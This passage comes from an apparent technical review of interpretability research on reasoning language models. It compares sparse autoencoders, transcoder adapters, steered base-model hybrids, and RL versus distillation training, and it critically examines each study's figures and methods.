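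In a small test on 100 MATH problems, the distilled model solved 81 without steering. Steering along three of the suppressors, one at a time and only for the first 100 tokens, gave 79, 81 and 84 correct answers, and typically made the answers 21% to 39% longer. Steering along one promoter made them 45% longer and cut the number correct to 61. The features evidently change how the model writes, but this test gives no evidence that they make it better at mathematics.

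### Autoencoders trained on reasoning models

A plain sparse autoencoder is trained on only one model's activations, so it can find features in a reasoning model but can't show which of them are new. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) trained one with 65,536 features on layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and then separately compared the reasoning model with its base.

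To find candidate features, the researchers picked ten words that DeepSeek-R1 uses far more often than ordinary written solutions do. They scored each feature by how much of its activity fell within a few tokens of those words, favouring features that responded to many of the ten over those that responded to one. They then read examples for the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to express uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

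Amplifying one of the 46 features raised the distilled model's score on the 2024 AIME from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems out of 30. On the 500 MATH problems, scores rose by at most 2.2 percentage points, and answers were up to about 20% longer. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Galichin and colleagues chose nine of the ten features they tested for doing best on the same MATH problems.

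To compare the distilled model with its base, they first trained an autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B's activations on general text. They then continued its training on the distilled model's activations, on reasoning text, or on both, and looked for each of the 46 features at every stage. They counted a feature as present if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some feature in the autoencoder.

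| Model read by the autoencoder | Text | Share of the 46 features present |
|---|---|---|
| Base | General | 0% |
| Distilled | General | 0% |
| Base | Reasoning | 4% |
| Distilled | Reasoning | 51% or 60%, depending on the order of training |

Galichin and colleagues conclude that the features emerge only with reasoning training. The jump from 4% to 60% is large, and the text is of the same kind in both cases, so distillation clearly changed something. But the method misses many features, since it failed to detect at least 40% of them even in the model they came from. An autoencoder also has room for a limited number of features and leaves out directions that do little to reduce its error, so a weak version of a feature could be in the base model's activations but not in its autoencoder. Ward and colleagues derived their backtracking direction from the activations of this same base model.

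Many of these features may also respond to words that accompany reasoning rather than to the reasoning itself. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* on several models, including the distilled Llama with Galichin and colleagues' autoencoder. They took the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text, and inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature into the web text. This raised the activity of 77 of the 100 features with one set of reasoning text and 59 with another. They then sampled 20 of the remaining features in each case and had Gemini 3 Pro write counterexamples, such as ordinary text that activated the feature or a paraphrase of real reasoning that didn't, and all the sampled features failed this test.

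Their standard is strict because a single feature has to track reasoning through any change of wording, and they acknowledge that the information could be spread over many features. They also selected candidates by a different rule from Galichin and colleagues, so the 46 hand-checked features may not be among those that failed. Some of the failures may come from training autoencoders on one token at a time. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) compared these autoencoders with ones trained on longer chunks of text. After telltale words were removed, a chunk-level autoencoder still recognised 66% of backtracking passages, while the token-level ones recognised under 5%.

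The interpretability company Goodfire also trained two autoencoders on the full 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1, whose training alternated SFT and RL. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) describes features for backtracking and an unusual response to steering. Steering too strongly with a feature normally makes a model fixate on it until its text becomes incoherent, but with some features R1 first went back to its normal behaviour. Goodfire suspects that R1 detects when its internal state is confused and corrects for it. That would fit Ward and colleagues' finding that the distilled Llama wrote "wait" more often when they added random noise. But Goodfire reports no comparison with DeepSeek-V3-Base, so its results can't show which features the training added.

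### Modelling the change itself

Most of a crosscoder's features represent what two models have in common. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025), Dumas, Minder and Nanda instead trained a sparse autoencoder directly on the difference between the two models' activations. They added the learned difference to the activations of the base Gemma 2 2B and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. This closed 88% of the gap between the models' predictions, compared with 60% for a crosscoder.

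Transcoder adapters apply a similar idea to the computation inside the MLPs. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, introduced them and applied them to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. (Nathan Hu, the first author, is not the Hu of the Open-Reasoner-Zero paper.)

They begin with the distilled model and replace the MLP in each of its 28 layers with the base model's. Next to each base MLP they place an adapter, a small network T that has to supply what is missing:

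MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_distilled(x)

Suppose that for some input the base MLP outputs (1, 0) and the distilled one outputs (1, 2). The adapter has to output the difference, (0, 2), which it could do with one feature of strength 2 and direction (0, 1). Each adapter has an encoder and a decoder, like an autoencoder, and 8,192 features, or about 229,000 across all layers. The full model uses the distilled model's attention and the base model's MLPs, and both stay frozen while the adapters are trained.

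The training text was 50,000 reasoning transcripts written by QwQ-32B, about 380 million tokens. Hu and colleagues minimised the sum of several losses:

- **Output loss.** This is the KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, between the adapter model's next-token predictions and the distilled model's.
- **Activation loss.** At each layer it compares the adapter model's activation ĥ with the distilled model's h, as ‖ĥ − h‖² / ‖h‖².
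- **Bridging losses.** One model runs up to a randomly chosen layer and passes its activation to the other model, which runs the remaining layers. The loss is how far the final prediction differs from the distilled model's. There is one loss for each direction of the handover, and together they stop later adapters from quietly making up for the errors of earlier ones.
- **Sparsity loss.** This is the usual autoencoder penalty on active features.

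The sparsity loss is the same type that produced misleading results in the crosscoders, but here it can't make a shared feature look new, because an adapter has no base-model directions that the loss could remove. Every adapter feature describes a change in computation, but the concept behind it isn't necessarily new. The feature may read a signal that the base model already had and use it differently.

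Hu and colleagues trained five adapters with different sparsity settings, which had between 0.1 and 10 active features per layer at a typical token. On text from the distilled model, the base model's most likely next token differed from the distilled model's 39.2% of the time. The sparsest adapter reduced this to 13.6%, and the densest reduced it to 9.2%. Fine-tuning the replaced MLPs in full, without sparsity, reduced it to 8.5%, so the adapters lose little by being sparse.

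The adapter model keeps the distilled model's attention, so it might reason well even without the adapters. To rule this out, Hu and colleagues tested a swapped-MLP baseline, which is the distilled model with the base model's MLPs and no adapters. It solved 5.0% of the 2025 AIME problems and 56.0% of the MATH problems. Its answers averaged about 1,200 tokens, while the distilled model's average about 4,000 on MATH and 13,000 on AIME. Neither adding worked examples to the prompt nor refitting the normalisation layers helped the baseline.

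With the adapters, answers grew to about the distilled model's length, and accuracy closed most of the gap between the base and distilled models. The share of the gap recovered is (adapter − base) / (distilled − base), so a base score of 40%, a distilled score of 80% and an adapter score of 70% would give 75%. Hu and colleagues typically recovered 50% to 90%, depending on the benchmark and the adapter. The MLPs they fine-tuned in full fell short by a similar amount, so they attribute the remaining gap to training on QwQ-32B's text rather than DeepSeek-R1's.

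The baseline shows that distillation's changes to attention are not enough by themselves to produce reasoning. Testing whether they are necessary would take the reverse experiment, which combines the base model's attention with the distilled model's MLPs. The baseline may also understate what attention contributes, because part of its poor score may reflect a mismatch between its attention and MLP weights. They were never trained together, and about 32% of the baseline's answers broke down into repetition.

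### What the adapter features respond to

Hu and colleagues took 250 features from each layer of the adapter with 1.4 active features per layer, and had GPT-5-mini sort all 7,000 by the passages that activated them and the tokens they promoted. About 48% looked like features from any language model, responding to punctuation or common words. Another 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science and code. Only 8.6% related to habits distinctive of reasoning models. Hu and colleagues infer that more of this training's effect may come from added domain knowledge than from mechanisms specific to reasoning.

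The percentages depend heavily on the definition of reasoning. Under the judge's instructions, only hesitation, self-correction, checking and thinking aloud counted as reasoning. Connectives such as "therefore" counted as general language, and phrases such as "let x be" counted as technical content. A feature that helped the model choose a better algebraic step would therefore count as technical, though many people would call it reasoning. The transcripts were also 71% mathematics, 21% code and 8% science, so features had many opportunities to fire on technical text. The percentages also count every feature equally, whatever its effect on the answer. Removing the technical features and measuring how far accuracy falls would test their effect directly.

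Hu and colleagues ran that kind of test on the hesitation features, the group they studied most closely.

### Tracing one "wait"

The adapter model worked on a 2025 AIME problem that asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 has to divide 56, so b is 21 or 49 and the sum is 70. After about 1,100 tokens the model correctly wrote that the sum was 70, and its most likely next token was "Wait".

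To find out why, Hu and colleagues built an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens the model has read, the active adapter features, and the predicted token. Each connection is an estimate of how much one node contributed to another, including through the base model's MLPs. The base model's computation has no nodes, so the only internal features in the graph are those the adapters added.

The features that contributed most to "Wait" directly promote the word, and Hu and colleagues call them hesitation output features. They depended on very few other adapter features. Some of their input came from template features, which fire only on the formatting tokens that mark off parts of the prompt. The rest came directly from the tokens in the text, which suggests that the hesitation features respond to signals the base model already computes. Earlier uses of "wait" also contributed directly,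 so the model may partly be continuing a pattern.

The answer, "70", contributed almost nothing to "Wait" in the graph, and no adapter feature checked the result or represented doubt. Graphs for other cases looked similar, including one where a typo in the prompt seemed to have confused the model. At least in these examples, "Wait" seems to come more from something like a general tendency to hesitate, triggered by the prompt's format, than from doubt about the answer.

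To test this account on whole responses, Hu and colleagues searched all 229,000 features for members of the two groups. They counted a feature as a hesitation output feature if the ten tokens it promoted most included "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively", and found 4,812. They counted a feature as a template feature if at least 80% of its strongest activations were at one fixed position in the prompt's formatting, and found 811. These 5,623 features are about 2.4% of the total. Hu and colleagues then removed them from the adapters and, in a separate test, added only these adapter features to the swapped-MLP baseline.

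| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapters | 5.5 |
| Adapters without hesitation output features | 1.5 |
| Adapters without either group | 0.5 |
| Swapped-MLP baseline | close to 0 |
| Baseline with template features only | 0.2 |
| Baseline with hesitation output features only | 1.5 |
| Baseline with both groups | 8.2 |

Adding or removing as many as 50,000 random features had less effect. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it is unsurprising that removing the hesitation features reduces "wait", because they chose those features for promoting such words. The results of adding features to the baseline are more informative. The template features did almost nothing alone but multiplied the effect of the hesitation features, as the graph predicted. With both groups added, the baseline produced even more hesitation words than the full adapter model.

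Removing both groups also cut the average response from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Accuracy did not change on MATH, the AMC mathematics contest, or GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the harder 2025 AIME, it fell from 26% to 20%. Hu and colleagues then suppressed the same features in the distilled model itself by subtracting them at half strength. This also shortened responses, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy. Most of this model's hesitation appears unnecessary on easier problems, though some may help on hard ones.

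### What the adapters leave out

The lack of a checking feature is weaker evidence than it looks, because adapters model only the changes to the MLPs. If the base model already checks its answers in some form, the graph has no node for that computation, and it has none for changes to attention. In the Countdown model that Lee and colleagues trained by RL, checking depended on attention heads that look up the target number, and a transcoder adapter would have no features for them. The hesitation mechanism also involves attention, because template features fire in the prompt and only attention can carry their signal to a token written more than a thousand tokens later. The heads that carry it come from the distilled model, and distillation may have changed them.

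The choice of models also limits the result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B learned from text full of "wait", so it is unsurprising that it has thousands of features for producing the word. Kou and colleagues found that RL rarely teaches the word to a base model that doesn't already use it, so adapters for such a model after RL would probably contain few hesitation features. The difference between RL and SFT seems to extend beyond hesitation, since *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) used crosscoders to compare RL and SFT versions of the same base model and found far fewer model-specific features after RL. It is less clear whether RL alone would produce the features for technical content, because distillation could have taught the model mathematics through the teacher's worked solutions. Adapters trained on an RL-only model could show whether those features appear without the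 solutions.

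## Does training teach new reasoning steps, or when to use old ones?

Lists of changed features don't show whether the base model could have reasoned well without the changes. Venhoff and colleagues tested this by trying to rebuild the reasoning model from its base, a method they call constructive model diffing. The base model wrote the answers, while the reasoning model decided when to steer it and towards what kind of step. This recovered about three quarters of the reasoning model's extra accuracy for models trained only by RL, and very little for distilled models. They conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, whereas distillation adds new steps. The claim about RL is plausible, though the reasoning model also chose the kind of step, which is more help than "when" suggests. The claim about distillation is weaker, because the reconstruction may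 have failed for other reasons.

### Building the steered hybrid

Venhoff and colleagues first used their small sentence-level autoencoders to list the steps that each reasoning model uses, treating each feature as a category of step. A language model wrote a title and description for each category after reading 100 of the sentences that activated the feature most and 100 random sentences from the same group. To decide how many categories to use, they scored autoencoders of different sizes on how reliably a language model could sort sentences using the descriptions, how well sentences fitted their categories, and how distinct the categories were. The scores generally levelled off at 10 to 20 categories, and the autoencoders they chose had between 5 and 15.

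Most of the categories are ordinary. The ten for Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B include "Algebraic Manipulation Steps", "Answer Declarations" and "Legal Findings and Conclusions". The legal category appears because the reasoning text came from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions on law and many other subjects. To check the automatic labels, people wrote their own for the 7B model's 15 categories, and 14 matched.

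An autoencoder finds directions along which activations vary, and pushing a model along one of them need not produce the behaviour. Venhoff and colleagues therefore trained a new steering vector in the base model for each category, which they call a category vector. They collected the reasoning model's answers to 9,794 questions, about half of them from the MATH dataset and the rest from science and general reasoning sets, and ran the base model over this text. Wherever the base model's most likely next token differed from the one in the answer, they passed the reasoning model's activation through the autoencoder and labelled the position with the strongest category. Training then adjusted the vectors to make the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's token:

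h′ = h + α(h, c) · v_c

loss = −ln p(t | h′)

Here h is the base model's activation about 37% of the way through its layers, v_c is the vector for category c, and t is the token that the reasoning model wrote. A small network computes the strength α from h. Steering that raises the base model's probability for t from 0.02 to 0.30 would lower the loss from 3.9 to 1.2. The base model's weights stay fixed. For each pair of models, the researchers trained three sets of vectors and kept the set that worked best on 788 questions held back for this purpose.

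The steered hybrid writes an answer one token at a time. At each step, both models predict the next token from the text so far. If their predictions match, the hybrid writes that token. If they differ, the autoencoder picks the strongest category in the reasoning model's activation, and the base model predicts again with that category's vector added. For example, after a provisional result, the base model might predict "Therefore" and the reasoning model "However". If the strongest category is checking work, its vector would push the base model towards a check. The base model still produces the word, so it might write "Let's" instead of "However".

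In one example, the hybrid of Qwen2.5-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B had to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| for a quadratic ax² + bx + c that stays between −1 and 1 for x from 0 to 1. It first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, then tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1 and gave the correct answer, 17. The base model got the problem wrong without steering. The hybrid steered about 12% of the tokens in its answer.

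### How much of the accuracy came back

Venhoff and colleagues measure success by the gap recovered, which here is the share of the accuracy difference between the base and reasoning models that the hybrid closes. Hu and colleagues also measured the gap recovered for their adapters.

The clearest comparison is between two reasoning models trained from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B, and tested on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

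| Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model alone | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (RL only) | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 20.7 / 34.7 = 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (distillation only) | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 5.4 / 36.5 = 15% |

The two reasoning models are about equally accurate, and the base model scored almost the same in both tests, so differences in ability or in the size of the gap can't explain the result. Across GSM8K (a set of grade-school word problems), MATH500 and 1,000 further MATH problems, the four Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs recovered about 76% of the gap on average. The 32B pair recovered much less on MATH500, at 60%, and the 7B pair was also below average on MATH problems. Higher figures for the two smallest models or for GSM8K, the easiest of the three tests, must therefore have raised the average.

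Venhoff and colleagues report an average recovery of 11% for the distilled pairs. The two smallest pairs recovered almost nothing, and the 14B and 32B pairs recovered about 15% to 20%. These four figures can't average much more than 10%, so the 11% probably includes QwQ-32B, which recovered about 20%. Without it, the distilled average would be between 8% and 9%, which slightly widens the contrast with RL.

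The 1.5B comparison is less clean than the 32B one because the 1.5B distilled model started from a base already specialised in mathematics. In an earlier round of tests, that base scored 83.8% on GSM8K and the distilled model scored 80.8%, so there was no gap to recover.

Base scores also depend on the prompt, as Kou and colleagues showed, and on how researchers grade the answers. Nasvytis (2025), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the GSM8K test on the 1.5B distilled pair with the original researchers' code and could not match the published figures. Accepting more answer formats raised the base model's score on the same answers from 66.4% to 78.4%. The hybrid was the least accurate of the three models under either grading rule.

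Steering could recover some accuracy by getting a base model to state its answer clearly. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B, 28% of the steered tokens on MATH500 were in the category "Answer Declarations". At 32B, the most common category was "Performing Calculations", with 37%, so formatting probably plays a smaller part.

### How the conclusion changed

The claim that reasoning models learn "when" to reason comes from an earlier version of the paper, which Venhoff and colleagues posted in October 2025 under the same title. None of the reasoning models in that version had been trained by RL alone. Four of the five were distilled, and the fifth was QwQ-32B. Venhoff and colleagues still concluded that RL primarily teaches models when to use abilities they already have, and suggested that distillation might do the same. By January 2026, the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning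 Models* had repeated this conclusion as a result about RL-trained models.

The later version added the four Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs, and the figures for the original five pairs fell sharply.

| Reasoning model | Gap recovered on MATH500, October 2025 | Average on three benchmarks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.7% | about 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3.5% | about 0% |
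| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 60.4% | about 15–20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.1% | about 15–20% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | about 20% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, four sizes | not tested | about 76% |

The columns cover different benchmarks, but on MATH500 alone the 32B distilled pair's recovery fell from 57% to 15%. Much of the drop probably comes from a change in how the hybrid chose its tokens. In 2025, the hybrid tried several steering strengths and kept the token to which the reasoning model gave the highest probability. In the smaller models it also tried steering different stretches of the preceding text, with as many as 50 settings for models up to 14B. With a narrower search, the 14B pair's recovery fell from 60.4% to 38.7%, and the Llama hybrid scored 22.4%, below its own base model's 27.8%. The reasoning model was therefore choosing among candidate tokens, which is much more than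 deciding when to steer. The 2026 method doesn't search this way, because the strength network sets the strength from the base model's activation.

The 2025 version also tested which parts of the hybrid mattered, using the QwQ-32B pair on MATH500. Besides the category vectors, that hybrid had a bias vector trained to capture the general style of the reasoning model's answers. The researchers tried the bias vector alone, the full hybrid with categories picked at random, and the full hybrid with random vectors in place of the trained ones.

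| Version of the hybrid | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no steering | 63.4% | 0% |
| Bias vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| Random vectors, with bias | 77.2% | 60% |
| Random categories, with bias | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |

The bias vector, which made the base model's answers more self-contained and explanatory, closed more than half the gap on its own. Adding the matching vector for each category gained about 7 more points. That is some evidence that the category vectors have specific effects, but the same base model scored 59.4% in one of the paper's comparisons and 63.4% in another, so part of the 7 points could be noise. The random-category test also randomizes which step the base model is pushed towards, so it is at least as much evidence that the choice of step matters as that timing does.

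Venhoff and colleagues also seem to have reclassified QwQ-32B. An abstract on the website of ICML, the machine learning conference that published the final paper, compares five RL-trained models with four distilled ones. The final version has four of each and one "mixed" model, QwQ-32B, which was presumably the fifth RL-trained model in the abstract. Its recovery of about 20% is close to that of the larger distilled models, although its training ended with RL. This fits the view that imitation leaves changes that later RL doesn't undo. It also means that all the evidence for high recovery after RL comes from one family of models, which one team trained with one recipe from Qwen2.5 bases.

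### What the reasoning model contributes

In the steered hybrid, the base model writes the text, but the reasoning model reads all of it and makes a prediction at every token. The reasoning model also wrote the text that the category vectors were trained to reproduce. The base model therefore gets help from the reasoning model both while it writes and through the vectors' training.

Venhoff and colleagues argue that a hybrid with only 5 to 15 vectors, applied sparsely, can't succeed by memorising outputs. So few vectors can't store the solutions to hundreds of problems, but this doesn't limit how much information the reasoning model can pass on during a particular answer. If 120 tokens in a 1,000-token answer are steered, the choice of which tokens to steer and which of 15 categories to use for each could carry up to about 1,000 bits, while a whole number from 0 to 999 takes only 10 bits.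 Nothing suggests that the hybrid transmits answers in this way, but the small number of vectors doesn't rule out substantial help from the reasoning model.

The network that sets the strength of the vectors is also trained. In a model with 1,536 numbers per activation, 15 category vectors hold about 23,000 numbers, while the first layer of this network has about 786,000 weights. Like the vectors, the network is trained on the reasoning model's text, and it learns when to apply them strongly or weakly. But both parts can affect the output only through the base model's remaining layers, which RL never changed. If adding a vector leads those layers to do a correct calculation, they could already do it, and this is the best argument for the claim that RL teaches when to use old reasoning steps.

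Knowing where to intervene is valuable in itself. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, used no steering vectors and let the reasoning model write a few of the tokens directly. At each position they computed a disagreement score,

s = −Σ p_base(y) ln p_reasoning(y)

where the sum runs over every possible next token y. The score is high when the base model favours tokens that the reasoning model considers unlikely. Where it spiked, the reasoning model wrote one token, and then the base model continued.

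One experiment paired Qwen3-0.6B-Base with the much larger Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, which was not trained by RL alone. Replacing about 4% of the small model's tokens with the larger model's raised its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 13.0% to 29.1%. Replacing 25% of the tokens raised it only to 26.4% when the positions were random and to 25.7% when they were at the start of the answer. The base model could do much of the routine work once a few tokens were right.

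The replaced tokens often set the direction of the answer. Shen and colleagues sorted tokens into planning words, such as "first", "so", "but" and "wait", and execution tokens, such as numbers and operators. Planning words made up 1.9% of the classified tokens in the base model's own answers and 33.3% of those the reasoning model wrote. The 8B reasoning model also supplied knowledge of its own. With about 13% of tokens replaced, the small model reached 52.4%, compared with 43.4% for the reasoning model of its own size. This was possible because the 8B model is better than both.

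These results fit the idea that base models go wrong at a few decisions and can carry out the steps in between. But "when" and "how" are harder to separate in reasoning itself than in the hybrid's design, because deciding when to check a result or split a problem into cases depends on the mathematics of the problem. Much of a person's skill at competition problems is knowing which familiar technique to try next. If RL teaches a model to make such choices well, the model has learned something new, even if it could already use every technique.

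### RL models stay closer to their base

The hybrid steers only where the two models disagree, so the share of steered tokens also measures how often they disagree. That share was 5% to 12% for the Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs, depending on the model and benchmark, 12% to 24% for the distilled pairs, and 22% to 29% for QwQ-32B. On MATH500, the hybrid built from Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B steered 12.2% of its tokens, while the one built from the distilled 32B model steered 23.4% and gained much less accuracy.

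An RL-trained model that predicts nearly the same tokens as its base model is easier to imitate, whatever the training taught it. RL works on the model's own attempts, so in many places where the two models disagree, the RL-trained model's token is probably the base model's second or third choice, and a small push would bring it to the top. A distilled model's token may instead come from the teacher's phrasing, which the base model might almost never produce. A hybrid could then fail to copy the distilled model's style even if the base model could do all the mathematics.

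Venhoff and colleagues present two findings as independent support for their conclusion, but the two are closely linked. The category vectors reached a much lower training loss for the RL-trained models, and the hybrids then recovered more of the gap. Both results depend on the same vectors, and the loss measures how well those vectors predict the reasoning model's tokens. If RL-trained models are simply closer to their bases, both findings would follow. Comparing an RL-trained model with a lightly distilled one that disagrees with the base equally often could separate the effect of closeness from that of the type of training.

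Other evidence indicates that RL can improve accuracy by changing when a model uses a behaviour it already has. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) studied models that can answer with or without long reasoning, depending on a few tokens in the prompt. Applying RL only in the non-reasoning mode made the models more accurate in that mode, and interventions on weights, activations and attention heads traced much of the gain to behaviour carried over from the reasoning mode. These models could already reason at length before this RL began, so the result does not show that an ordinary base model has the same ability.

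### Does a failed reconstruction mean new skills?

Venhoff and colleagues write in their summary for general readers that the failure with distilled models means training had taught those models "genuinely new skills". High recovery is good evidence that the base model could already perform the steps, since the hybrid performs them. Low recovery is harder to interpret, because the base model may lack the steps or the vectors may have been too crude to bring them out.

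Some details of the method could have made the vectors worse for distilled models. The training answers were cut off at 2,048 tokens, about half the average length that Hu and colleagues measured for a distilled model on MATH problems, so many answers from distilled models were probably incomplete. If checking and backtracking mostly come late in an answer, the vectors were trained on too few examples of them. There may also have been too few categories. For the 14B distilled pair on MATH500, 82% of steered tokens fell in the single category "Problem Restatement" and 17% in "Metacognitive Markers". A single vector is unlikely to represent everything the model does differently at the positions in that first category.

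Vectors at a single layer may be too weak. The transcoder adapters closed most of the gap for a distilled 7B model, but they work in every layer and use the distilled model's attention layers. This result supports both readings, because a richer intervention can reproduce much of what distillation did, and distillation changed more than a few vectors can express.

For the Llama pair, the answer depends heavily on the intervention. Category vectors recovered essentially none of the gap between Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. When Shen and colleagues had the distilled model write about 20% of the tokens and the base model write the rest, this recovered about 91% of the gap in pass@8, the probability that at least one of eight sampled answers is correct. The base model could evidently follow a line of reasoning once the distilled model had set the direction, which suggests that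 it already had the underlying skills.

The two experiments are not equivalent, though. One token in five is a lot of text, and a written "Wait" or "Let me check" gives the base model the step itself rather than a push towards it. Pass@8 is also easier to score well on than average accuracy. With Qwen3-0.6B, replacing 4% of the tokens closed about 90% of the gap in pass@8 but only 53% of the gap in accuracy. So the Llama result can't show that distillation taught nothing new, but it does show that near-zero recovery with category vectors is a poor measure of how far a base model is from reasoning well.

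Recovery among the distilled pairs also rose with the size of the base model, from zero at 1.5B and 8B to about 15–20% at 14B and 32B. Larger base models may already know more of the teacher's steps, or their directions may be easier to steer, which is how the 2025 version explained the small gains in small models. The recovery figures alone don't show which explanation is right.

### A direction without the wiring

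Category vectors worked in RL-trained pairs, whereas the backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B made the distilled model backtrack but not the base model. The groups' different methods mostly explain these seemingly conflicting results. Ward and colleagues averaged activations, which gives a direction that the base model uses to represent something. Venhoff and colleagues searched for directions that would change the base model's next token. A model can represent a concept in one direction without connecting it to any particular output, and a search for a direction that changes the output may find a different one.

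The near-zero recovery for the same pair of models is consistent with the base Llama having the representation but lacking the mechanism that turns it into backtracking, although the vectors' other weaknesses could also explain it. The high recovery in the RL-trained Qwen pairs suggests that at least some of that mechanism already existed in the base models, so the right steering produced the right kind of step. However, the pairs differ in base model as well as training method, and Llama seems less likely than Qwen to backtrack even before RL.

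Citations sometimes blur this distinction. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* cites the backtracking directions as a sign that base models already have certain reasoning abilities. Shen and colleagues cite Ward and colleagues as showing that steering can induce backtracking in base models, but that experiment found that it did not. A more direct test would apply Ward and colleagues' method to an RL-trained model and its base, such as Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. If a direction taken from the base model's activations made both models backtrack, the connections between that direction and backtracking would have existed before RL. If it worked only in the RL-trained model, RL would also build those connections, and so would teach more than when to use existing reasoning steps.

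### Results from mathematics only

Venhoff and colleagues used three benchmarks, all mathematical. Mathematics suits the hybrid because many mathematical steps are standard operations that a base model has seen often in pretraining. The categories came from a much wider range of subjects, and some, such as the one for legal conclusions, would rarely have applied to these tests.

Reasoning training helps more on some tasks than on others. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones on six benchmarks, and the reasoning models were more accurate on four. On MathVista and MMMU, which combine images with questions, 32% to 45% of the reasoning models' answers contained a logical error, compared with 53% to 55% for the instruction-tuned models. On a set of visual puzzles, the reasoning models recovered from errors more often. On LogiQA2, a set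 of logic questions that the paper classes as pattern matching, the instruction-tuned models were more accurate and recovered from errors more often. When neither kind of model made a detectable error, both were right 96% to 99% of the time.

The behaviours that reasoning training amplified most were not the ones that best predicted a correct answer. A model may therefore learn to check, restart or plan at moments that suit mathematics, then do the same on questions where doing so doesn't help. Testing the steered hybrids on such questions would show whether RL teaches when to use each step in general or only on problems like those in training.

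## Does reinforcement learning change features less than imitation does?

Reinforcement learning (RL) changes features less than imitation does, as researchers usually run the two kinds of training. When one group trained copies of the same base model on the same mathematics problems, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a teacher's solutions gave the model many features of its own, while RL gave it few. Studies of attention heads mostly point the same way. RL itself may not be the cause, because the RL runs also used learning rates 40 to 50 times lower and included no text from a teacher. The same group claims that a few dozen features explain why RL on mathematics helps with other subjects, but their experiment lacks a necessary control.

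### A matched comparison

Steered hybrids recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap for RL-trained models and 11% for distilled ones, but different teams also trained those models on different problems. Similarly, if a crosscoder found more new features in a distilled model, the cause might be the extra code or science in its training data. A fair test would train two copies of the same base model on the same problems, one with reinforcement learning and the other by imitation.

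In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) came close to this. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base and, separately, from Qwen2.5-7B, and used about 47,000 mathematics problems. For the RL copy, they ran GRPO with eight attempts per problem and a reward for matching the known answer. For the SFT copy, they had a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, write full solutions and trained on the correct ones. Each copy went through the problems once. The two copies shared the same problems, but only the SFT copy trained on another model's reasoning.

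The table gives the accuracy of each model, in percent. MATH500 is the only mathematics test in it.

| Test | Qwen3-4B: base / SFT / RL | Qwen2.5-7B: base / SFT / RL |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 26.0 / 68.4 / 77.0 | 40.0 / 69.2 / 71.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 23.6 / 25.8 / 27.2 | 28.4 / 26.4 / 32.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.1 / 19.6 / 50.5 | 77.6 / 30.1 / 76.1 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 31.7 / 31.2 / 32.7 | 33.7 / 31.2 / 36.1 |
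| SciQ (science) | 78.5 / 51.8 / 89.5 | 86.9 / 79.4 / 90.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.0 / 34.4 / 39.3 | 41.9 / 37.0 / 42.5 |

The RL copies did at least as well as the SFT copies in mathematics, so if RL changed fewer features, it wasn't because it had taught the model less. Outside mathematics, SFT often lowered scores, while RL moved them by less than 5 points in eight of the ten comparisons. The largest gain, on CommonsenseQA, started from a base score of 20.1%, about what guessing gives on questions with five options. Qwen3-4B-Base probably knew many of the answers but could not use the format, so part of the apparent generalization may be the model learning to answer multiple-choice questions.

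### One crosscoder for three models

Shi and colleagues first trained one crosscoder on the SFT copy and its base model, and another on the RL copy and its base model. In both crosscoders, most features scored near 0.5 on Baek and Tegmark's normalized relative norm, so the two models share them. The SFT crosscoder had a substantial number of features above 0.8, some of them close to 1, and a smaller group near 0 that only the base model used. The RL crosscoder had very few features near 0 or above 0.8.

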